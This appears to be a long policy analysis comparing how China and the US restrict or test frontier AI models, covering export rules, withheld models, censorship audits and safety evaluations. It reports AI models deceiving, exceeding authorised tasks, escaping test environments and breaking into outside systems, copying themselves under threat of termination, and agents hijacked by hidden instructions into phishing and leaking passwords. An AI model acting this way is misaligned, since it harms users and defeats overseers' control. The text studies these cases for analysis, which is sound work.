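The exemptions are broad. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that, according to a Commerce Ministry spokesperson, the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company needs no export licence to let foreign customers use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because they receive only the model's answers. It would need one to install the same model on a foreign customer's servers.

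Technology that is already public is also exempt. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) notes that future open-source releases can receive automatic licences. The spokesperson said this procedure lets a company export more or less as soon as it reports the export.

Few existing models would therefore have much difficulty. According to 荣, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, but the weights of the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max are already public. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters and would qualify through its ranking, but its weights are also public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu cannot use that exemption.

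A company that wanted to sell a restricted model to one foreign buyer would need a licence that officials might refuse, but it could expect a licence automatically if it wanted to give the same model to the whole world. This makes more sense as a way for a government to protect its technology from foreign takeover than as a way to contain dangerous models. 荣 calls the new approach "technological sovereignty first", and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also places it within the competition with Washington.

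The Commerce Ministry gave safety as its first reason. Its spokesperson said that attackers could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and that the technology could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious groups obtained it. The ministry said that one aim of the controls was to keep AI under human control, and the spokesperson offered to work with other countries on AI "loss of control". These statements are better evidence of official concern than a speech, because they accompanied a measure with legal force. But apart from the ban on malicious code, which addresses misuse, little in the criteria would identify a model that people could not control. Much will depend on whether officials apply that ban to general-purpose models that can also write such code.

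### The first registrations

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control. It has to name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the price. The basic registration requirements do not include a safety test.

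DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October, six days after the announcement, and gone ahead with open-source release and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. 玉渊谭天 is the only source for this news, and it has an interest in showing that the rules don't harm business. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

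If the account is right, companies now have to notify a ministry of at least some open releases, which the filing procedure never clearly required, and officials have a new chance to object. But six days would be very little time to examine how a frontier model behaves, and 玉渊谭天 says the purpose of registration is to learn about companies' export plans.

玉渊谭天 also makes an argument for openness that is unusual in Chinese discussions of export control. It says that training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing its safety takes far fewer, so research institutes and government departments can examine a model once they have its weights. The argument is sound, but when a model is released publicly, outsiders start testing it after the copies can no longer be recalled.

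The public could comment on the catalogue until 15 November. Companies must keep registering until the ministries adopt a revised catalogue and put it into effect, and the ministries may change the thresholds before then.

### Washington's order against Anthropic

By then, the American government had gone further against a single developer than these Chinese measures did. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

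Officials gave more than one reason for the export controls. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported a senior official's claim that Anthropic had lost the government's trust by responding recklessly to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5. The Straits Times described a broader worry in the administration that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse American AI.

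These reasons call for different remedies. If the vulnerabilities made Fable dangerous in anyone's hands, a ban on foreigners would not have stopped American criminals from exploiting them. Better safeguards would make the model less useful to foreign spies but would not keep them out. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and The Straits Times reports that the controls on Fable ended after new safeguards were in place. That fits a concern about vulnerabilities better than one about spies, although the order itself was written to address foreign access.

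Mythos had never been open to the general public, and in early July only some trusted American organisations could use it. Chinese trade officials followed the affair like any other export measure. 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a Shenzhen government body, listed the ban on foreign use of two AI models among the week's American trade actions in its bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), and listed the ban's revocation two weeks later.

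This episode weakens the belief that only an authoritarian state can halt a leading company quickly. A federal department took two of the world's most capable models offline for 18 days without a new law from Congress. Beijing had eleven days' notice that Kimi K3's weights would be released that July, and it let Moonshot publish them early. The two cases are not quite comparable, since K3 was less capable than Fable across a wide range of tasks and American officials had more reason for concern.

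The order also worked because Anthropic had not published the weights. Cheung and Wang point out that the US government has no legal tool to control weights that a company has published. A Biden-era rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

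Officials gave two reasons, and neither was that Fable or Mythos had evaded Anthropic's control. The case shows that the US government can act fast when it wants to, but not that it would notice an unaligned model.

### Decisions by the companies

American companies began holding models back before their government did. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it for spam and disinformation. It released smaller versions first and the full model nine months later. Anthropic's initial decision to give Mythos only to trusted organisations was a similar but more serious case.

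Other decisions followed public failures. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, threatened some of its users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. The chatbot was modestly unaligned, but it could do little except talk. Microsoft kept it available but limited conversations to five exchanges after finding that long ones confused the model. The company began relaxing the limit within days.

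In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company later admitted that some of its testers had felt something was off before the release. Managers released the update anyway, giving more weight to encouraging measurements and to trial users who liked the new version.

xAI's Grok is a worse advertisement for leaving such decisions to companies. In July 2025, the chatbot praised Hitler in public posts on X. xAI deleted posts, briefly restricted the chatbot and removed an instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect answers. It launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day. Within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. A Chinese company whose chatbot had insulted the Party in the same way could hardly have expected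 such treatment, though a Chinese official's anger would also have been about speech.

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorised.

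OpenAI stopped a frontier model before release because of the model's behavior, and accepted the delay. If Chinese officials had stopped a Chinese company's model for the same reason, that would be among the best possible evidence for the claim about China. The American case supports a narrower claim, that a company with a safety team can sometimes catch an unaligned model without the state forcing it to look.

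The importance of this case should not be overstated. A model that was better at deception might have passed the same tests. Shelving the launch did not necessarily stop OpenAI's staff from using the model, and a rival with lower standards could release something similar. OpenAI also returned to the market soon, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). That same month, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

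### How Beijing might treat a model like Mythos

In the Chinese cases above, officials never acted because of something a model had done by itself. Perhaps they have not yet faced a model that frightened them enough. In July 2026 ChinaTalk tried to predict how they would respond to one, using an imaginary Zhipu model, GLM 6, that can find software weaknesses as well as Mythos can.

In the first scenario, Zhipu publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model, as it has done before. A few days later, security researchers discover how good the model is at hacking. The Chinese government cannot recall the weights. It is worried about the danger but pleased with the commercial success, and it decides to accept the release. Officials then tighten licensing for the next model and start checking for hacking ability as well as political content.

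The second scenario is modelled on Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos first to organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. Chinese ministries and state companies such as State Grid get GLM 6 first, while the Ministry of State Security searches it for ways to attack foreign systems. Once the government shares responsibility for the model, no official wants to be the one who approved its release, so the evaluations drag on for months. A weakened version is eventually released because of fear of falling further behind the United States.

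In the third case, the state keeps the full model for itself. The public receives a version with its hacking skills removed, and the outside world hears only rumours until Chinese cyberattacks increase.

Four contributors put odds on these outcomes, in per cent:

| Contributor | Open release | Trusted users first | State keeps the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20 | 65 | 15 |
| Aqib | 45 | 45 | 10 |
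| Lily | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Irene | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Average | 32.5 | 45 | 22.5 |

Together they estimate about a two-in-three chance that Beijing would restrict such a model. Jordan reasons that the benefits of open release, such as goodwill abroad, are spread thinly, while the harm would fall on a security apparatus that does not want to share hacking tools. Aqib has thought an open release more likely since K3 came out without fuss, and he sees no sign that the government monitors new models for hacking or biological risks. Lily worries that everyone with the expertise to brief the leadership also has a stake in the AI race.

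Irene gives the most weight to secrecy because China has hidden large projects before. The state kept its nuclear, missile and satellite programme secret for years, and under Mao it built factory towns in remote regions to hide them from foreign spies. She argues that a model is easier to hide than a factory, but that finding staff could be harder. China has few leading researchers, many of them with overseas experience, and Beijing is probably wary of bringing some of them into secret work.

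These are informed guesses, made three months before Announcement No. 48. Automatic licences for open-source releases fit the first scenario better than the other two, though officials could still make an exception for a model that alarmed them.

In the second scenario, officials who fear blame may delay every powerful model, including an unaligned one whose hidden aims they have not detected. The argument from regime security has mostly overlooked this mechanism. Officials do not have to understand the danger to be cautious in this way, but they do have to fear blame for a release more than blame for losing to the Americans, and in ChinaTalk's account that eventually changes.

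In the third scenario, keeping the model from the public prevents an open release, but the state would run it inside government and military systems, with fewer outsiders to test it. If the model had aims of its own, it would already be in a position to do harm.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who acted | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft | The chatbot | For good | Offensive posts | Speech |
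| BabyQ and XiaoBing, 2017 | Tencent | Both chatbots on QQ | Unclear | "Adjusting" the services | Political speech |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | The largest version | Nine months | Spam and disinformation | Misuse |
| ChatYuan, 2023 | Unclear | The chatbot service | Unclear | Violations of laws and regulations | Political speech |
| Bing, 2023 | Microsoft | Long conversations only | Strictest limit for days | Long chats confused the model | Unintended behaviour, in words |
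| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | The update | For good | Excessive flattery | Unintended behaviour, in words |
| Grok, 2025 | xAI | Some posts and functions | Briefly | Hateful posts | Speech |
| Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic | General release | Still limited in July | Skill at hacking | Misuse |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic | All access | 18 days; Mythos stayed limited | Handling of vulnerabilities; foreign intelligence | Misuse and foreign access |
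| Talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, 2026 | Chinese Commerce Ministry | Nothing | – | Protecting advanced AI | Foreign access |
| Announcement No. 48, October 2026 | Chinese commerce and science ministries | No known release; registration comes first | Until the new catalogue takes effect | Preventing misuse; human control | Foreign access and misuse |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | The planned October release | Shelved; GPT-6.2 came out in November | Failed alignment standards | The model's own conduct |

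### Why American cases are easier to see

The table includes only cases that became public, so it does not show how often each country stops a model. When Anthropic disabled Fable, customers around the world noticed at once, and an official blamed the company in the press. OpenAI's safety chief spoke publicly about GPT-6.1 Astra by name. The Chinese talks became public only because three people spoke to Reuters without permission, and neither the ministries nor the companies would comment.

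Chinese regulators could stop a release without leaving a record. The CAC publishes the services it has accepted, so a model it refused would be missing from the list, as would any model its developer never submitted. Aqib notes that developers are in regular informal contact with regulators and would probably seek approval before releasing something alarming. An official could discourage a release in a phone call, and the company would have good reason to tell investors that the model needed more work.

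Some American cases stay hidden too. The administration kept its testing framework from the public, so a request under it to delay a model might never become public. Companies can also abandon a model before outsiders know about it. But an American employee who thinks the public should know can go to a newspaper with much less risk of prison than a Chinese employee.

Suppose, for illustration, that each country had held back three models because of their conduct, and that each American case had a 50 per cent chance of becoming public and each Chinese case a 10 per cent chance. There would be an 88 per cent chance of hearing about at least one American case, but only a 27 per cent chance of hearing about at least one Chinese case. Somebody who knew of GPT-6.1 Astra and of no Chinese equivalent would therefore have learned very little about which country was more careful.

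The cases that would best support the claim that state control deters the release of unaligned AI in China are also the hardest to document. A chatbot that fails in public leaves screenshots, even in a censored country, but if officials stopped an unaligned model before its release, few people outside the company and the ministry would have seen it.

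## What tests show about how the models behave

Outsiders seldom learn why Chinese officials approve a model, but they can test it afterwards. If strict political control made developers more careful in general, Chinese models should refuse dangerous requests more reliably than American ones and stick more closely to the tasks people give them. The best evidence is about censorship, which researchers have studied much more thoroughly than either of these behaviors.

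### Refusals in Chinese and English

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

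The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. The overall gap was larger than the gap between Chinese and English versions of the same question, so Chinese-language training data cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower rate, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish a cause. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

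A newer study gives a better idea of what the models guard against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the cities and the name of the government. The models refused these shares of the English requests, in per cent:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
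|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers named Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests for help organising people, compared with 33 per cent of requests for help expressing an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in *support* of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors were also more worried about crowds than about criticism, so the models' refusals in effect reflect part of the Party's view of what threatens it.

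The table shows this slant in American models too. Osmonbekov's *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to Beijing's position when researchers asked in Chinese instead of English. Neither model's developer is subject to Chinese censorship, so the slant probably comes from the Chinese text that the models learned from.

An audit that counts only refusals will miss some of the censorship, because models sometimes deflect instead, by hedging heavily or recommending an official channel. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected in 23 per cent of political answers, compared with 2 per cent in English.

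The official line also appears in answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, describes a test in which four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China replaced much or all of the answer in 24 per cent of English responses and 59 per cent of Mandarin ones.

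Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14 per cent in both languages, while Zhipu's GLM-5 rose from 8 per cent in English to 62 per cent in Mandarin. These figures are rougher than those of Liu and colleagues, because CEIAS asked each question once, had another AI model score the answers and reached the models through an intermediary that may alter their behaviour.

### Filters and weights

A developer can censor a model by training it, which changes the weights, or by adding a separate filter that blocks forbidden words. People who download an open-weight model get the trained censorship but not the filter.

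DeepSeek has used both filters in its app and censorship within the model itself. In the official app, filters monitor the conversation and interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as Taiwan, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). But CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the downloaded R1 model, with no filter, still refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time. In some cases the model drew up a detailed plan in its visible reasoning and then replied that it could not help. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature, a recurring pattern of internal activity, for alignment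 with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

Other companies seem to have relied more on the filter, at least at first. When Nancy Yu compared chatbots for ChinaTalk in early 2024, Alibaba's and Baichuan's answered differently on Hugging Face than on their approved Chinese platforms, while DeepSeek's followed the Party line on both.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects differed clearly from those of a mostly Western set of models, but that the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. A host can add its own instructions or settings, so a model's origin does not fully determine what its users see.

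Political training is also fairly easy to get around. Liu and colleagues used a program to reword English requests that the Chinese models had refused, and the models then gave the forbidden help in 74.5 per cent of cases. Across all the models, those that refused most often were no harder to trick.

### Obedient answers and safe aims

These audits are good evidence that the Chinese state, acting through developers, can shape what a model says, including in copies that run abroad. They are weak evidence about the model's aims, because nobody can check an aim against a rule the way a censor can check an answer.

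The training also seems to change the models' behaviour more than their understanding. When Liu and colleagues asked three of the Chinese models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, the models recognised that 95 per cent of the requests for criticism alone involved no mobilisation. Yet the Chinese models had refused 42 per cent of the requests for help with criticising a government. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers and found that the two differed most when a question mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilising language.

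The developer wanted this behavior, so it does not mean that the models have hidden aims. It shows that a model can give approved answers while its reasoning contains something else, which a tester who read only the answers would miss.

A refusal can make a model look safer than it is. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated or worsened the claim 62 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 45 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 13 per cent. The models from Mistral, a French company, did so more than 87 per cent of the time, so the ranking does not match the political systems of the developers' home countries.

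Quelle and colleagues then tested factually grounded claims critical of China. Every Chinese developer's models except Zhipu's GLM-5.2 wrote the post less often than they did for harmless claims, by 55 to 78 percentage points. Some of their apparent caution about propaganda was therefore avoidance of criticism of China.

### Harmful requests and hijacked agents

Tests of harmful requests are more relevant to the question. In September 2025, NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, published results for DeepSeek that seemed to count against the idea that political control makes models safer. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's training, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

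CAISI also tested hijacking, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in an email, website or file so that an AI agent reading it will follow them instead of its user's. DeepSeek's agents were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulated office, they sent phishing emails and handed over passwords.

Those numbers no longer describe the best Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) tested four malicious tasks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each pairing of task and location, the testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When a program kept devising new attacks, the model resisted for longer than other Chinese open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

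It also refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

GLM-5.2 was also the exception in the test by Quelle and colleagues, and its predecessor, GLM-5, inserted the least Party rhetoric when answering CEIAS's English questions. So the Chinese model that best resisted hijacking comes from a developer that applies comparatively light political control to its models, at least in English. One developer is too few to establish a pattern, but the opposite result would have been more likely if political strictness generally made models safer.

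### The Kimi K3 assessment

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the model's weights. The testers first used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 weaknesses in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The model has to turn each weakness into a working attack. The testers also gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

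| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The American ExploitBench average comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

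K3's single complete attack shows it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself if somebody tells it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and nothing happened if the model set off an alarm, so a real company would be harder to attack. The testers called their results preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone.

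K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Its limited skill therefore offered more protection than its training did, and newer models tend to be more skilled.

The timing also bears on Webster's inference that Beijing saw no unacceptable risk in K3. Before the weights came out, Chinese officials could read in a free public report that the model was far behind the American frontier in hacking and that its safeguards did not block offensive work. The model's lag in hacking gave them a reason to allow the release, and if they read about the safeguards, that did not lead them to stop it.

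These official tests measured what a model could do, which requests it would comply with and how easily an outsider could redirect it. None was designed to find out whether a model has aims of its own.

### Chinese tests of deception and control

Some of the most relevant tests are Chinese. Dongrui Liu, Yi Yu and colleagues at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory selected eight Chinese and five American models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a study of hacking, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. One new scenario tested whether a model under persistent threat of termination would copy itself to other machines. Others examined agents that pick up unsafe habits from their own accumulated memory. The researchers found that reminding these agents to be safe gave only superficial protection.

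The legal standard for Chinese chatbots requires none of this. The study shows that people in China know how to look for an unaligned model, which answers one of the doubts about the argument from regime security. It does not show that regulators use the results. The evaluation also ended in January 2026, before the year's strongest Chinese models came out.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety in China, runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers around the world. For its first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, it tested whether models lie. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30 per cent scored below 50, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. By May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was reporting that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A model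 that is better at refusing harmful requests is therefore not necessarily easier to control, and developers may be improving the safeguards that users and regulators can most easily see.

### Models that exceeded their limits in 2026

In 2026, models from both countries acted outside the limits set for them. In The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), researchers at the American company Frontier Security said that the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped a test environment built by UK AISI. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also escaped their test environments, and some then broke into outside organisations' systems.

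The American incidents were more serious, but the American models were also better at hacking, and their developers reported the breaches themselves. An outside company revealed K3's escape on 7 August, eleven days after its weights became public. Its founder blamed missing safeguards, a more ordinary failing than a hidden aim. Even so, neither China's filing system nor the American companies' larger safety teams had produced a model that reliably stayed contained.

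The incidents mainly count against a strong form of the Chinese claim, because fear of losing control did not lead anyone in China to find this behaviour in time to keep K3's weights private. The incidents don't show that American oversight is better, since the American models got further.

### Does political training do harm elsewhere?

A developer that trains a model to withhold facts might make it less honest or less careful in general. The most direct evidence is a test of DeepSeek-R1 by CrowdStrike, which gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, in 121 combinations. Without these details, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the details mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the share was 27.2 per cent.

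In another experiment, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur group. The site let any visitor open the administrator's page and see users' data. When asked for a football fan club's website, R1 built one with less serious faults.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike sent each task five times, so each combination had 250 responses. This makes the 8.2-point difference about 2.2 standard errors (the usual measure of chance variation). Among 120 combinations, at least one gap that large could easily arise by chance. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when its prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, and chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

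CrowdStrike, which sells security software, says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It guesses that the cause is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way also behaves badly on unrelated tasks. R1 might have learned to associate certain groups with something bad and therefore behaved badly when they were mentioned.

Laboratory experiments make this plausible. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that models trained on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice became dishonest about other things. Contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the training data was enough to cause this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, when trained on a mix of insecure code and good examples, seemed aligned in ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers when the instructions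 mentioned coding.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) takes the argument further and raises the possibility that a model trained to deny one thing about itself will report less faithfully on everything. The paper focuses on what models say about their own consciousness.

None of these experiments trained a model to censor politics and then measured how it behaved. Political training may also differ from the training they used. A model that says "I can't discuss that" withholds information without lying, but one that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist gives a false answer. Any damage to honesty would probably depend on how much the training rewards false answers.

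Some of the skill Chinese developers gain from censoring models might, however, help them make the models' conduct safer. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship. If alignment and censorship use the same methods, Chinese developers practice them every time they prepare a model for filing.

A fairly simple experiment could test both possibilities. Researchers would train one copy of an untrained model to follow the Party line and another to refuse to discuss an equal number of harmless subjects, then compare how often each lies, writes insecure code or resists a shutdown. Without this experiment, the evidence for harmful side effects is suggestive, and the evidence for beneficial ones is weaker.

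### Who runs the tests

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls chip exports to China. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* connects CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek with a government plan to secure American leadership in AI. The evaluation also counted how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is weak evidence about safety.

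CAISI's test setups can favour American models. When testing ability, it switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that these would not lower their scores. When testing safety, it switched the safeguards on, because the public uses the models with them, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters. Both choices are reasonable, and CAISI discloses them. Zhipu's online service might have blocked more requests than the model did without filters, but people who download the weights do not get the service's protections.

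The results do not look like propaganda, because CAISI praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and the K3 assessment undercut Washington's alarm about Chinese hacking. Anyone with the hardware can check the ExploitBench scores, but outsiders cannot check the private tests of hijacking and malicious requests in the same way.

UK AISI has a smaller stake because Britain has no leading developer to protect, though the institute works closely with CAISI. It has also disclosed an incident during its own testing in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

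Chinese testers also have ties to the government or to developers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, invites companies to register their models for safety tests and issues certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). A company that expects to do badly can choose not to register. Concordia AI calls itself independent, but it wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with three of Zhipu's staff (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Such cooperation may make a developer safer, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

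Concordia's 2025 report found that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for safeguards. CAISI had also rated American models ahead that autumn, so national bias alone is a poor explanation for the gap at the time.

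## What leaders, scientists and the public say

Outsiders have to rely mostly on speeches, articles and surveys to infer what a government fears, because tests of the AI models it oversees cannot show this. By late 2026 Xi Jinping was speaking about losing control of AI more openly than Donald Trump, but he had promised very little that anyone could hold him to.

### How loss of control entered Chinese leaders' language

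Scientists were the first in China to raise AI safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese interest in the subject to a small group of researchers in the late 2010s. The group gained standing in 2023, when prominent Chinese figures attended the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park and signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 included a loss-of-control scenario.

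The top leaders took longer. When Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he asked countries to make AI accessible, innovate together and govern it jointly. His main announcements, according to Geopolitechs (2025), were an action plan on global governance and a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi raised loss of control in January 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, but he was discussing future technologies in general. On 8 July he told an audience of scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes his change in tone as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

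Nine days later Xi gave the opening speech in Shanghai himself. According to the *Full text* of Xi's speech (2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end he said governments should keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI.

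The phrase takes up part of one sentence in a speech mostly about development and cooperation. Xi's specific promises were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, new AI centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He gave no date, agency or test for preventing loss of control. He also encouraged open-source AI and objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American trade restrictions.

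*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, lists Xi's sentence first among its evidence that China wants to coordinate. MIRI is an American institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The sentence is fair evidence that Xi takes the possibility seriously enough to mention it in front of foreign leaders, but weaker evidence that he would give anything up to prevent it.

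### What "control" means in these speeches

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that Chinese leaders mean more by "control" than preventing a rogue system. Arcesati makes a similar point. The word "controllable" (可控) has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The term Xi used in Shanghai, 失控, is narrower and probably refers to AI systems going wrong. But Arcesati finds it unclear from this speech or other signals whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way safety researchers do.

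But Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, and inherent risks could include flaws in how a model is built. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought this part of the speech notable because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it in a list. She told DigiChina that Beijing had treated the safety of underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and was paying more attention now that they were near the frontier. She added that Chinese leaders also have more reason to reassure the foreign customers they hope to win. They may therefore talk about safety to compete for customers as well as because they are worried.

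Chen Yixin, who heads China's main intelligence service as minister of state security, has been more explicit about what he fears. In an essay published on 13 September 2026, he listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security, as Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* Chen wrote about hostile forces using fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and warned that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could set off unrest. According to The Straits Times, he also said that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

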